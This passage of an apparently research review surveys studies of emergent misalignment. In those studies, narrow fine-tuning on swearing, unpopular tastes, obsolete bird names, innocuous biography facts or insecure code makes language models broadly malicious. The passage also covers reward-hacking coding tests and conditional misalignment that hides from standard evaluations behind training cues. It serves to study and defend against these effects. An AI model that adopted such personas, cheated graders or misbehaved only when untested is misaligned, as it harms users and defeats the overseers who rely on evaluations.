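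Hunter therefore read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst. Only 10 were clearly malicious, and another 2 were selfish without being malicious. The other 63 were neither, which shows how badly the judge's scores could mislead. Because Hunter read only the worst-rated answers, 10 out of 75 is not the rate at which the model misbehaved. The copy trained on ordinary answers produced no malicious ones.

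Most of the answers were merely rude. When asked for one wish, the model demanded a complete FBI file connected with the rock band The Doors. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage, and justified them by their benefits to people. Even its worst answers, such as one that asked the user to track down a woman who had left, resembled the behaviour of an unpleasant person. Hunter contrasts these answers with the cartoonish evil of models trained on insecure code, and concludes that they fit the character of someone who swears a lot.

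The experiment provides good evidence that tone can change a model's persona, but weaker evidence that tone can change a model's values. The evidence on values comes from ten answers by one small model. The person who ran the experiment did the classification mainly alone, and family members checked ten of the classifications. The fine-tuned model was also less coherent, so some of its odd answers may have come from confusion. The two training sets didn't match exactly, because the ordinary set kept answers whose rewrites had been rejected, but Hunter doubts that this mattered.

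Hunter also suggests a simpler mechanism, in which fine-tuning only made swear words more probable and each swear word then made a hostile continuation more probable, as it would in much human writing. One could test this by giving the original model the start of an answer, up to the first swear word, and letting it write the rest. If its continuations were just as hostile, the fine-tuning would have changed little besides the model's vocabulary. Hunter reports that commercial assistants rarely swear unless a user directly asks them to, but show some misalignment when they do swear, even without fine-tuning.

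### Unpopular tastes

Another experiment used training data that contained neither swearing nor harmful content. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) started from the observation that misaligned models showed a preference for art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike. The models shared this preference even though researchers had trained them on different data, including medical disinformation, lies and examples of cheating. Woodruff tested whether training a model on unpopular tastes would, in turn, make it misaligned.

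In each training example, a user asks an open question about taste, and the reply names something unpopular, such as accordion polka remixes. The user hasn't asked for a popular answer, so the reply neither disobeys nor harms anyone. Woodruff picked unpopular preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 generate more, without mentioning harmful behaviour. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the questions from the insecure-code study. That is about a third of the rate Betley and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code.

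Woodruff then varied the training data to find out what caused the effect:

- **Popularity.** Popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused notably less misalignment.
- **Length.** Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when longer replies explained the preference.
- **Strength.** They also did so when the replies expressed the preference mildly.

The results were similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Woodruff concludes that the models became misaligned because the tastes were unpopular. The control with popular tastes supports this well, since it rules out that having opinions is enough to make a model misaligned. The mild replies are also evidence against the idea that the model had only learned to be provocative.

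But a commenter on the post pointed out that the model may have learned to give unpopular answers in general, rather than malicious ones. Fraud and cruelty are unpopular, so a model that favours whatever most people reject would sometimes recommend them. One could test this with questions whose ethical answer is unpopular, such as whether to give a friend blunt but useful criticism. A contrary model should choose the ethical answer and a malicious one the unethical answer. Knowing which tendency the model had learned would help predict what it will do next, but either would be a change in values caused by training on harmless tastes.

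### Is any unusual data enough?

Popularity may also be irrelevant, and any sufficiently odd data might have the same effect. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on 200 correct, harmless answers that each mentioned excrement. For example, the answer to a question about improving crop yields recommended manure. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the data. Bostock then sampled 200 of the fine-tuned model's answers to each of the eight questions. Most were harmless, but a few were not, including one in which the model wanted to hack into government systems and another in which it encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products.

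A control model, trained on ordinary answers to the same questions, gave fewer harmful answers. But Bostock noticed a weakness in this comparison. The average loss started at about 6 for the excrement answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and both fell to about 1. Since the loss is −log p, the model initially assigned a typical token of the excrement answers a probability of about 0.2%, compared with 5% for the ordinary ones. Training on the excrement answers therefore had to change the model much more. The same could be true of Woodruff's unpopular tastes, because a model presumably assigns them lower probability than popular ones.

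The size of the change can't fully explain the misalignment. In the comments on Bostock's post, another researcher described rewriting the excrement answers in mystical language about the unity of all things. The loss started even higher, at about 7, but the trained model was less misaligned. Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code study, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself produce misaligned answers 1% to 2% of the time. Small effects from odd data are therefore hard to interpret without a control model trained on ordinary data.

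Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B as part of a broader criticism in their position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They used 5,000 examples of unpopular taste and 200 answers involving excrement. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on the tastes (54 of 918) and 4.52% after training on excrement (47 of 1,039). Another team had found a rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately harmful code. In models of this kind, odd but harmless data therefore seems to cause about as much measured misalignment as some harmful data.

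This weakens the claim that malicious intent in the training data is necessary. It also supports the idea that data with harmless content but an unusual manner can change a model's behaviour, if the judge classified the answers correctly. Gupta and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show whether the models acquired a bad character, lost some of their safety training or simply became less capable. The last possibility is a concern for the tastes data, because almost a quarter of the model's 1,200 answers were too incoherent to count.

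### How much the judge matters

Gupta and colleagues then scored the same answers in different ways. They used two judge models and varied whether an answer with a score exactly on a threshold counted as misaligned. For one judge, they also replaced the single most probable score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by probability. The ranges in the table show the effect of the threshold rule.

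| Judge | Scoring method | Unpopular tastes | Excrement answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Single score | 3.7% to 9.6% | 3.2% to 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Single score | 8.0% to 12.9% | 5.2% to 7.2% |

The measured misalignment from unpopular tastes can therefore more than triple without any change in the answers. Judges tend to give round scores such as 30, so many answers fall exactly on the threshold. Averaging the possible scores avoids this problem. Gupta and colleagues also object that the judge's instructions usually begin with a worry that the model might be harmful, which could bias the judge towards finding harm.

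These faults mainly affect absolute rates. A comparison between two models is safer if the same judge scores both and treats their styles alike. Woodruff's popular and unpopular tastes should produce fairly similar styles of answer, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the figure of 15.9%. Hunter's comparison is less trustworthy because only one of the two models swears and the judge marks swearing down.

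Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, each of which needs its own evidence. A behavioural claim is about how often a model does something in a particular test. A functional claim is that the behaviour reliably causes some effect in realistic use, such as misleading people. A causal claim is about what produces the behaviour, and to support one, researchers must change the supposed cause and rule out other explanations. By this standard, Hunter's experiment supports a cautious behavioural claim. Woodruff's experiment goes further because it changed the popularity of the tastes, but it doesn't show whether the change worked through unpopularity or oddness. None of these studies measured effects on real users.

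Some researchers would reply that waiting for stronger evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is large, and that researchers find out what to study by running quick exploratory experiments. Gupta and colleagues accept both points. They think weak evidence can justify monitoring a model or investigating further, but that researchers shouldn't present it as conclusive.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that meets some of these demands. Its 3,202 items measure eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not enough to cause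 the misbehaviour.

They measured the increase in each behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, as Ivanova did for compliance. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. The usual misalignment rate is a poor way to compare the effects of swearing and insecure code because it can't show whether a model has become deceptive, prejudiced or just bad-tempered.

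Susceptibility varied a lot between models, from an average increase of 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen3.8's low figure may partly reflect the training method, which left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. The test relies on two judge models, and only one person checked their scores.

### Old bird names and a 19th-century persona

Old-fashioned words can change a model's persona without making it malicious or rude. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the reply gives an obsolete 19th-century name. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

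The training data mentioned no dates, states or inventions. The model evidently associated the old names with the period when people used them, and applied that period to unrelated subjects. Betley, Cocola and colleagues attribute this to a 19th-century persona that makes the training replies more probable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead explains emergent misalignment by how closely a test question resembles the training data.

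The answers about the telegraph and the 38 states concern facts, so they don't show a change in values. A model that answers as if it were the 1880s might also write that American women cannot vote for president, which was broadly true at the time. That answer would show a change in values only if the model also approved of the exclusion. A test of period values therefore needs to include questions about what is right, as well as questions of fact.

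In another experiment in the same study, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to name only Israeli dishes when a user asked for a dish. Its answers to political questions then became partisan in favour of Israel. The training had strengthened the model's internal features related to Israel in general, but not those related to Israeli food. This is a clearer case than the bird names of a value changing with an incidental property of the training data, because a preference for certain dishes has no bearing on who is right in a political dispute.

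Harmless personal details can also produce a malicious persona. Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each was harmless and could have applied to many people, so a developer who checked them one by one would have found nothing to remove. But training on all of them led the model to adopt Hitler's persona and become broadly misaligned. The researchers say they have no general theory for predicting which broad change a narrow dataset will cause.

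Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat found a similar spread with political material in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics answers that were factually defensible but leaned to the left or the right. The model's answers about criminal justice, the environment and cultural tastes shifted in the same direction. The training data already contained a political slant, so only the extent of the spread is surprising. The link between politics and taste fits Woodruff's result, in which training on tastes changed answers about other subjects.

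Period values are easier to explain when the training text expresses them. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 593 novels and other works of fiction, grouped by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The share of responses that portrayed women in leadership roles rose from 8% for the earliest decade to 22% for the latest. Those models could learn views about women from the stories, but a list of old bird names contains none. If training on such a list changed a model's opinions, the change would have to come from what the model had already learned about the people who used those names.

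## Why narrow training changes a model's character

Researchers have two main explanations for why training a model on something narrow, such as a list of old bird names, can change its behavior in other areas. According to the persona explanation, style is evidence about who is speaking, so training moves the model towards the kind of speaker who uses that style, including that speaker's values. According to the similarity explanation, training changes how the model answers the training prompts, and the change spreads to other prompts to the extent that the model represents them as similar.

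### Style as evidence about the speaker

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present the strongest version of the persona explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A base model has to predict text by many kinds of people, so it learns what kinds there are and how each writes. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues expect that training a model to answer prompt x with reply y makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply.

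This would explain why Betley and colleagues saw broad misalignment after training on insecure code but not after training on the same code written for a class. Only the first kind of training suggests a malicious character, who would also give bad advice about marriage. Descriptions can also give a model evidence about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

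A small calculation shows how harmless style could bring values with it. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 against a rude persona before fine-tuning, and each training reply is full of swear words that make it 50 times likelier to come from a rude persona than from a polite one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50 for each example:

```
odds of a rude persona after n examples = (1/99) × 50ⁿ
```

After one example, the odds of a rude persona are 50 to 99, or a probability of about 34%. After two, they are 2,500 to 99, or about 96%. If rude personas give hostile advice 20% of the time and polite ones 1% of the time, the two examples raise the chance of hostile advice from 1.2% to about 19%, although neither training reply was hostile. If the user had asked for the swearing, a polite persona might well have sworn too. If a rude persona were then only 1.2 times as likely to swear as a polite one,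 instead of 50 times, the probability of a rude persona after two examples would be only 1.4%.

The calculation only illustrates the idea. Training adjusts weights to make the target replies more probable, without computing odds over personas. Two examples would hardly change a real model, and the calculation treats each example as independent evidence, but 2,000 similar rewrites are not independent. Training can still have a similar effect because strengthening a persona the model already represents can make all the replies more probable at once, which is an efficient way to reduce the loss.

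### Persona features inside the models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such personas in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to find which latents became more active after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving the answers coherent.

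The most effective latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other latents concern sarcasm, which is as much a way of speaking as a character trait. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

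The team selected latents for their effect on misalignment, so the success of steering with them is unsurprising. Two other results are more informative. The toxic persona latent's activity distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the usual questions revealed no misbehaviour at that level.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which can't describe a character, so the character probably came from the model. In its written reasoning, one such model referred to a "bad boy persona". The change was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.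 This is easier to explain if fine-tuning switched the model to a persona it already had than if fine-tuning built new values.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single latent made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. To find out which texts these latents respond to, the team ran a million web documents through the models. Some latents responded to villains and domination. Others, related to sarcasm, responded to a mocking tone in texts on very different subjects. The documents came from an open collection because the models' own pretraining data is secret. A strong response also doesn't prove that similar documents created the latent.

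Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents. After light editing into question-and-answer form, the human-written texts mostly made the models incoherent. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. But when GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, up to 10.4% of answers became misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. New pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect (4.0% in the same model and setting), so the subject matter contributed to the misalignment, but the text also had to be in a suitable form.

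It is unclear whether the missing factor was the form of an answer or the phrasing typical of a language model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) trained models on only human-written answers from a chemistry question-and-answer site, and the models became broadly misaligned, which suggests that the factor was the form. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted ones caused some too, so part of the effect may be damage from fine-tuning in general.

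### Removing the persona during training

If fine-tuning works through personas the model already has, blocking those personas should prevent the broad change. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 14B. The model read each reply in a set twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the reply's words were identical both times, the difference in activations reflects the described speaker. Four subject areas, including medicine and code, shared a small group of directions for this difference.

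Nadaf extracted directions for writing style in the same way. The overlap between the persona and style groups was 0.18, where 1 would mean they coincide. About 82% of the persona group lies outside the style group, but the overlap is roughly a hundred times what would be expected by chance. In this model, at least, style and character are linked but mostly distinct.

Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, led it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These tests are unusually direct because Nadaf fixed the directions before fine-tuning any model.

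However, the model that couldn't use the persona directions also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. The intervention may have removed its ability to portray any reckless adviser, including the narrow one. This model also didn't reproduce the contrast that the persona explanation was meant to account for. Its answers were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the version written for teaching. All the rates come from one fairly small model.

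Training may change a model's whole character, rather than teach only the narrow habit, because the broad change is easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues showed at ICLR 2026 that general misalignment is much easier for training to reach than narrow misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to get a narrower result by varying how the learning rate changed while they trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice. No schedule they tried taught the model the advice equally well with clearly less broad misalignment. These results fit the persona explanation, though a broad solution could be easier to reach for reasons unrelated to personas.

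### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If a model has taken on a single malicious persona, that persona should show up in how the model describes itself as well as in its advice. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* with six versions of Qwen2.5 32B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful data. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

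The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the aligned system every time, although the security and legal versions were among the most harmful. The financial version chose its own harmful answer over an alternative 99% of the time, while the insecure-code version did so only 14% of the time.

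Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different data produces different personas, some of them inconsistent. A defender of the persona explanation could reply that a deceitful character would also claim to be aligned and disown its harmful answers. That is possible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because the explanation would then fit whether or not the model claimed to be aligned. The reply also doesn't explain why bad legal advice would lead to a deceitful character and bad medical advice to an openly villainous one.

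### Similarity to the training data

In its strongest form, the similarity explanation treats emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, which doesn't require the model to adopt a malicious character. A model that learns to answer one set of prompts badly will also answer other prompts badly, especially those it represents similarly. This surprises people because they group prompts by subject, while the model may group an innocent question about boredom with a request for medical advice, since both invite open-ended suggestions.

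Li and colleagues make this case in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six assistant models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. Their test prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. They kept 822 prompts that a small model, told to be evil, had managed to answer in an evil way. For each one they measured its distance from the training data:

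```
distance = 1 − cos( a, m )
```

Here a is the prompt's activation vector in the model before fine-tuning, and m is the average vector of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored how evil each answer was, from 0 to 100. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. We can therefore predict a lot about where misbehaviour will appear from the original model's representations alone.

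The figure overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the best-performing layer, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three kinds of advice, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain the result with insecure code, where nearby prompts did not tend to be more open-ended.

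Zhang and colleagues provide independent support. In their models, activations on test prompts before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after it.

### Changing only the format

If similarity matters, changing the format of the training data should change how far misbehaviour spreads, even if the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice and Woodruff's unpopular tastes as coding tasks, and the insecure code as advice. In the original tastes data, for example, a user asks what music the model likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

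The usual test questions look more like requests for advice than like coding tasks. As expected, the data caused less misalignment when it was formatted as code, by an average of 52.5%. This is strong evidence that how a model's character changes depends on the form of the training examples as well as on what they recommend.

But the persona explanation also predicts a drop. A programmer who types praise for out-of-tune recorders into a function may just be filling in a placeholder, so the words are weaker evidence of the speaker's taste than they would be in conversation. The rewriting changed both the similarity to the test questions and the evidence about the speaker, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

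A second test concerns the directions along which models become misaligned. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same misalignment direction. Li and colleagues found this only when the datasets had similar formats:

| Model | Two training datasets | Average cosine similarity of their directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
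| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Erasing some directions made misalignment worse. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Erasing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but erasing the direction found in the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A safeguard that relies on one direction for all models could therefore make some of them more misaligned. The result is also evidence against the idea that a single evil persona is behind every case, though not against the idea that there are several personas.

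### Comparing fine-tuned models with models told to be evil

Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either told to be evil in a system prompt or shown eight evil answers. On 2,000 unfiltered prompts, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 for those with the evil system prompt and 0.43 for those shown examples. The fine-tuned models tended to be more evil on prompts closer to their training data, whereas a model playing a villain seems to be evil regardless of the subject.

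The correlation averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models. With the evil system prompt, it was 0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. Fine-tuning Olmo gave almost the same correlation (−0.65), so in that model the prompted persona followed the same pattern as fine-tuning. The comparison also assumes that a persona acquired through training would behave like one requested in a prompt, but the persona explanation doesn't require this.

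Distance from the training data also doesn't reliably predict how evil scores change when a question is paraphrased or has random tokens added to the end, which matters for the study of style. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the eight standard questions, the scores for one question could vary by more than 50 points, although its meaning had hardly changed. A direction fitted to predict evil scores from activations did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. So the original model's activations contain information about which wordings will bring out misbehaviour, but overall similarity to the training data is too crude a measure to capture it.

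### Where behaviour spreads and what spreads

The two explanations mostly answer different questions. Similarity to the training data predicts which prompts will make a model misbehave, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on bird names starts to treat the telegraph as a recent invention. The persona explanation predicts what else will change, but it doesn't explain why the change is stronger on some prompts than on others. The two conflict only in their extreme versions, where fine-tuning either replaces the model's whole character on every prompt or teaches it to copy the training behaviour without any idea of who is speaking.

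*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the second extreme. The researchers trained Qwen3.6 27B on false versions of 12 recent facts, using two sets of replies. One set came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. Both sets used the same question templates, had replies of similar length and contained no harmful content, but training on the story-based replies caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

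Within the first set, models that still represented the true fact most strongly after training were also the most misaligned, with one exception. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to this inconsistency between what a model asserts and what it represents as true. That fits the persona explanation, because a person who says something false is lying only if they know it is false. Similarity between prompts can't easily explain the difference between the sets, since their questions were alike. But the usual internal measures of personas, which are directions for traits such as dishonesty, also failed to predict which set would do more harm, because they responded about equally to both.

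### Damage to the model's range of characters

Fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than make it adopt a darker one. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call this persona-model collapse. They had four large models play each of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about morality ten times each in every role.

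The answers became more extreme after training on insecure code. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. A measure of how stable the answers were for one role fell by an average of 75% across the four models, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. Most of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, and only the rest could help explain misalignment.

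Costa and Vicente also examined how activations in Qwen3 235B varied across 1,000 roles. They counted the effective number of directions in that variation:

```
effective directions = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²
```

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If ten directions vary equally, the result is 10, and if one direction dominates, it is close to 1. In the last layer, the number fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Moving every role equally far towards villainy would not change this number, so such a shift cannot explain the drop. However, the difference between insecure and secure code averaged only half a percentage point over all layers. Secure code is also a poor control for this model, because training on it reduced the coherence of the model's ordinary answers from 99 to 46 out of 100.

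Without a role to play, most of the insecure-code models still rated care and fairness highly. The original models rated both low when told to play a toxic character. This agrees with Li and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning doesn't simply make a model adopt a villain persona. But the collapse explanation still relies on personas, and Costa and Vicente think collapse could accompany a shift to a darker character.

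### Distance between personas

The Persona Hierarchy Model brings the two explanations closer together because it treats similarity between personas as measurable. Zhao and colleagues had found that behaviour spreads less when a training prompt moves activations further from the default persona. To test the effect of changing that distance, they trained a model to respond to general web text under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. This brought the playful persona much closer to the default.

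They then taught the model to cheat on coding tests under the same playful prompt. Without the first step, it cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. With the first step, there was no difference. For flattery, the gap shrank from 26.0 points to 5.6, and for mentions of goblins only from 61.9 to 51.3. Reducing the distance between personas therefore made behaviour spread more widely, as the theory predicts, but the size of the effect varied greatly between behaviours. The experiments measured how far a trained behaviour spreads, so they don't show why training on swearing or bird names would give a model values that were never in the training data.

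The same theory suggests a way to limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for changing the default persona:

```
loss = task loss + average over x of KL( p₀(· | default, x) ‖ p(· | default, x) )
```

KL measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. Here p₀ is the original model, p is the model during training, and "default" means no added system prompt. The model can change freely under the training prompt but incurs a penalty for any change without it.

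With this penalty, Qwen3 4B learned to mention goblins in 61% of answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", but in only 4.5% under other prompts, compared with 39% without it. In reinforcement learning on coding problems with a faulty grader, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers with the ordinary method, depending on the prompt, and in at most 0.2% with a version of the penalty. That version raised accuracy under the training prompt from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% reached by ordinary training.

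The model had to discover the cheating during reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues suggest the penalty gave it fewer chances to do so. When supervised examples teach a bad behaviour directly, the model still learns it, but the penalty confines it to the training prompt. The penalty also made deliberately planted triggers more specific. A developer who tested only the default persona might then miss the misbehaviour, a risk known as conditional misalignment.

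### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Costa and Vicente propose a decisive test for a dispute within the persona explanation, over whether a shift of persona requires collapse. A researcher would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in many roles. If the Assistant still became malicious while other roles, including ones left out of the training, stayed varied and stable, then a shift of persona would not require collapse.

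A researcher could separate the effect of persona from the effect of similarity by keeping the training prompts fixed and changing only the apparent speaker. One set of replies to ordinary cooking questions might sound like a contemptuous critic, and another like an eccentric but kind great-aunt. Both sets would give the same harmless advice in the same layout and be equally improbable under the original model. The researcher would fine-tune a copy of the model on each set, then ask both copies moral questions that are less and less similar to the cooking questions.

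Because both training sets use the same prompts, every test question is equally far from both. If similarity alone matters, the models should differ in tone, especially on questions close to the training prompts, but give equally kind advice. If style is evidence about a speaker, the critic's model should also give crueller advice. If that difference in cruelty shrank as questions got further from the training prompts, both explanations would be right, with the persona determining which values change and similarity determining how far the changes spread.

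## Misbehaviour that appears only with cues from training

If misbehaviour is more likely on prompts that resemble the training data, a model could pass all its developer's tests and still behave badly on prompts nobody tried. Conditional misalignment is emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, point out that the original insecure-code experiment contained a partial case. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding.

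They propose that fine-tuning on bad examples changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. A simplified formula shows why the difference matters:

```
P(misaligned answer) = σ( u + v·k )
```

Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer are u + kv, where k is 1 if the prompt contains a cue from the bad training examples and 0 if it doesn't. Then u is the model's general tendency to give misaligned answers, and v is the amount the cue adds. If u is −6 and v is 5, the model gives misaligned answers 0.25% of the time without the cue and 27% of the time with it. Standard questions don't contain the cue, so they measure only u, and a remedy that lowers u will seem to work even if v stays high.

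### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues first tested whether mixing bad examples with good ones prevents emergent misalignment. They generated poisonous recipes for fish and seafood dishes and normal recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. A model could fit this data perfectly by poisoning only the fish and seafood dishes, while poisoning every dish would get most of the recipes wrong.

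The team then asked the eight questions from the insecure-code study, each in its usual form and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The table shows the results they highlight for GPT-4o after training on 20% poisonous recipes.

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Inviting historical figures to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
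| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish. On a standard truthfulness test with no mention of the sea, it did as well as the original GPT-4o.

The rates are low, and with 100 answers sampled per question, the 1.4% may represent very few answers. But the sea versions produced more misaligned answers on average at every mixture and in both models. Misbehaviour depended less strictly on the cue in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the usual questions even when only 10% of its training recipes were poisonous.

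### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

The second experiment mixed the insecure-code data with ordinary chat, for which GPT-4.1 had written helpful answers, so the good and bad examples had little in common. The team asked the model the eight questions with no system prompt, and again with one that told it to write its answer as a string inside a Python template. Only the required format differed between the two versions of each question, so they are closer to matched pairs than the fish questions are.

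| Model | Share of insecure code in training | No system prompt | Answer formatted as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When ordinary chat made up 10% of the training data, nearly all the misbehaviour that standard questions can detect disappeared. But with the coding cue, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour was less than 3 percentage points lower with 80% chat than with 10%. Some misbehaviour remained even when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. The format alone doesn't explain these results, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same coding prompt.

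Other coding cues also triggered misbehaviour. Putting a question inside a code template had a large effect, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a smaller one. The team found the same pattern in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. On some individual questions, misbehaviour was most common when insecure code made up an intermediate share of the training data, and became rarer as that share rose further. The team trained extra copies of the model to check that this wasn't noise.

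### Harmless training afterwards

A developer might try to remove emergent misalignment with further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary chat. After training on all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400.

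The team treats this as a hidden failure, since the model passes the standard test but misbehaves about ten times as often with the cue as without it. The result is still a large improvement over mixing the two kinds of data in one training set, which left a misbehaviour rate of 22.3% even with only 20% insecure code. Training on the good examples last therefore seems to help considerably.

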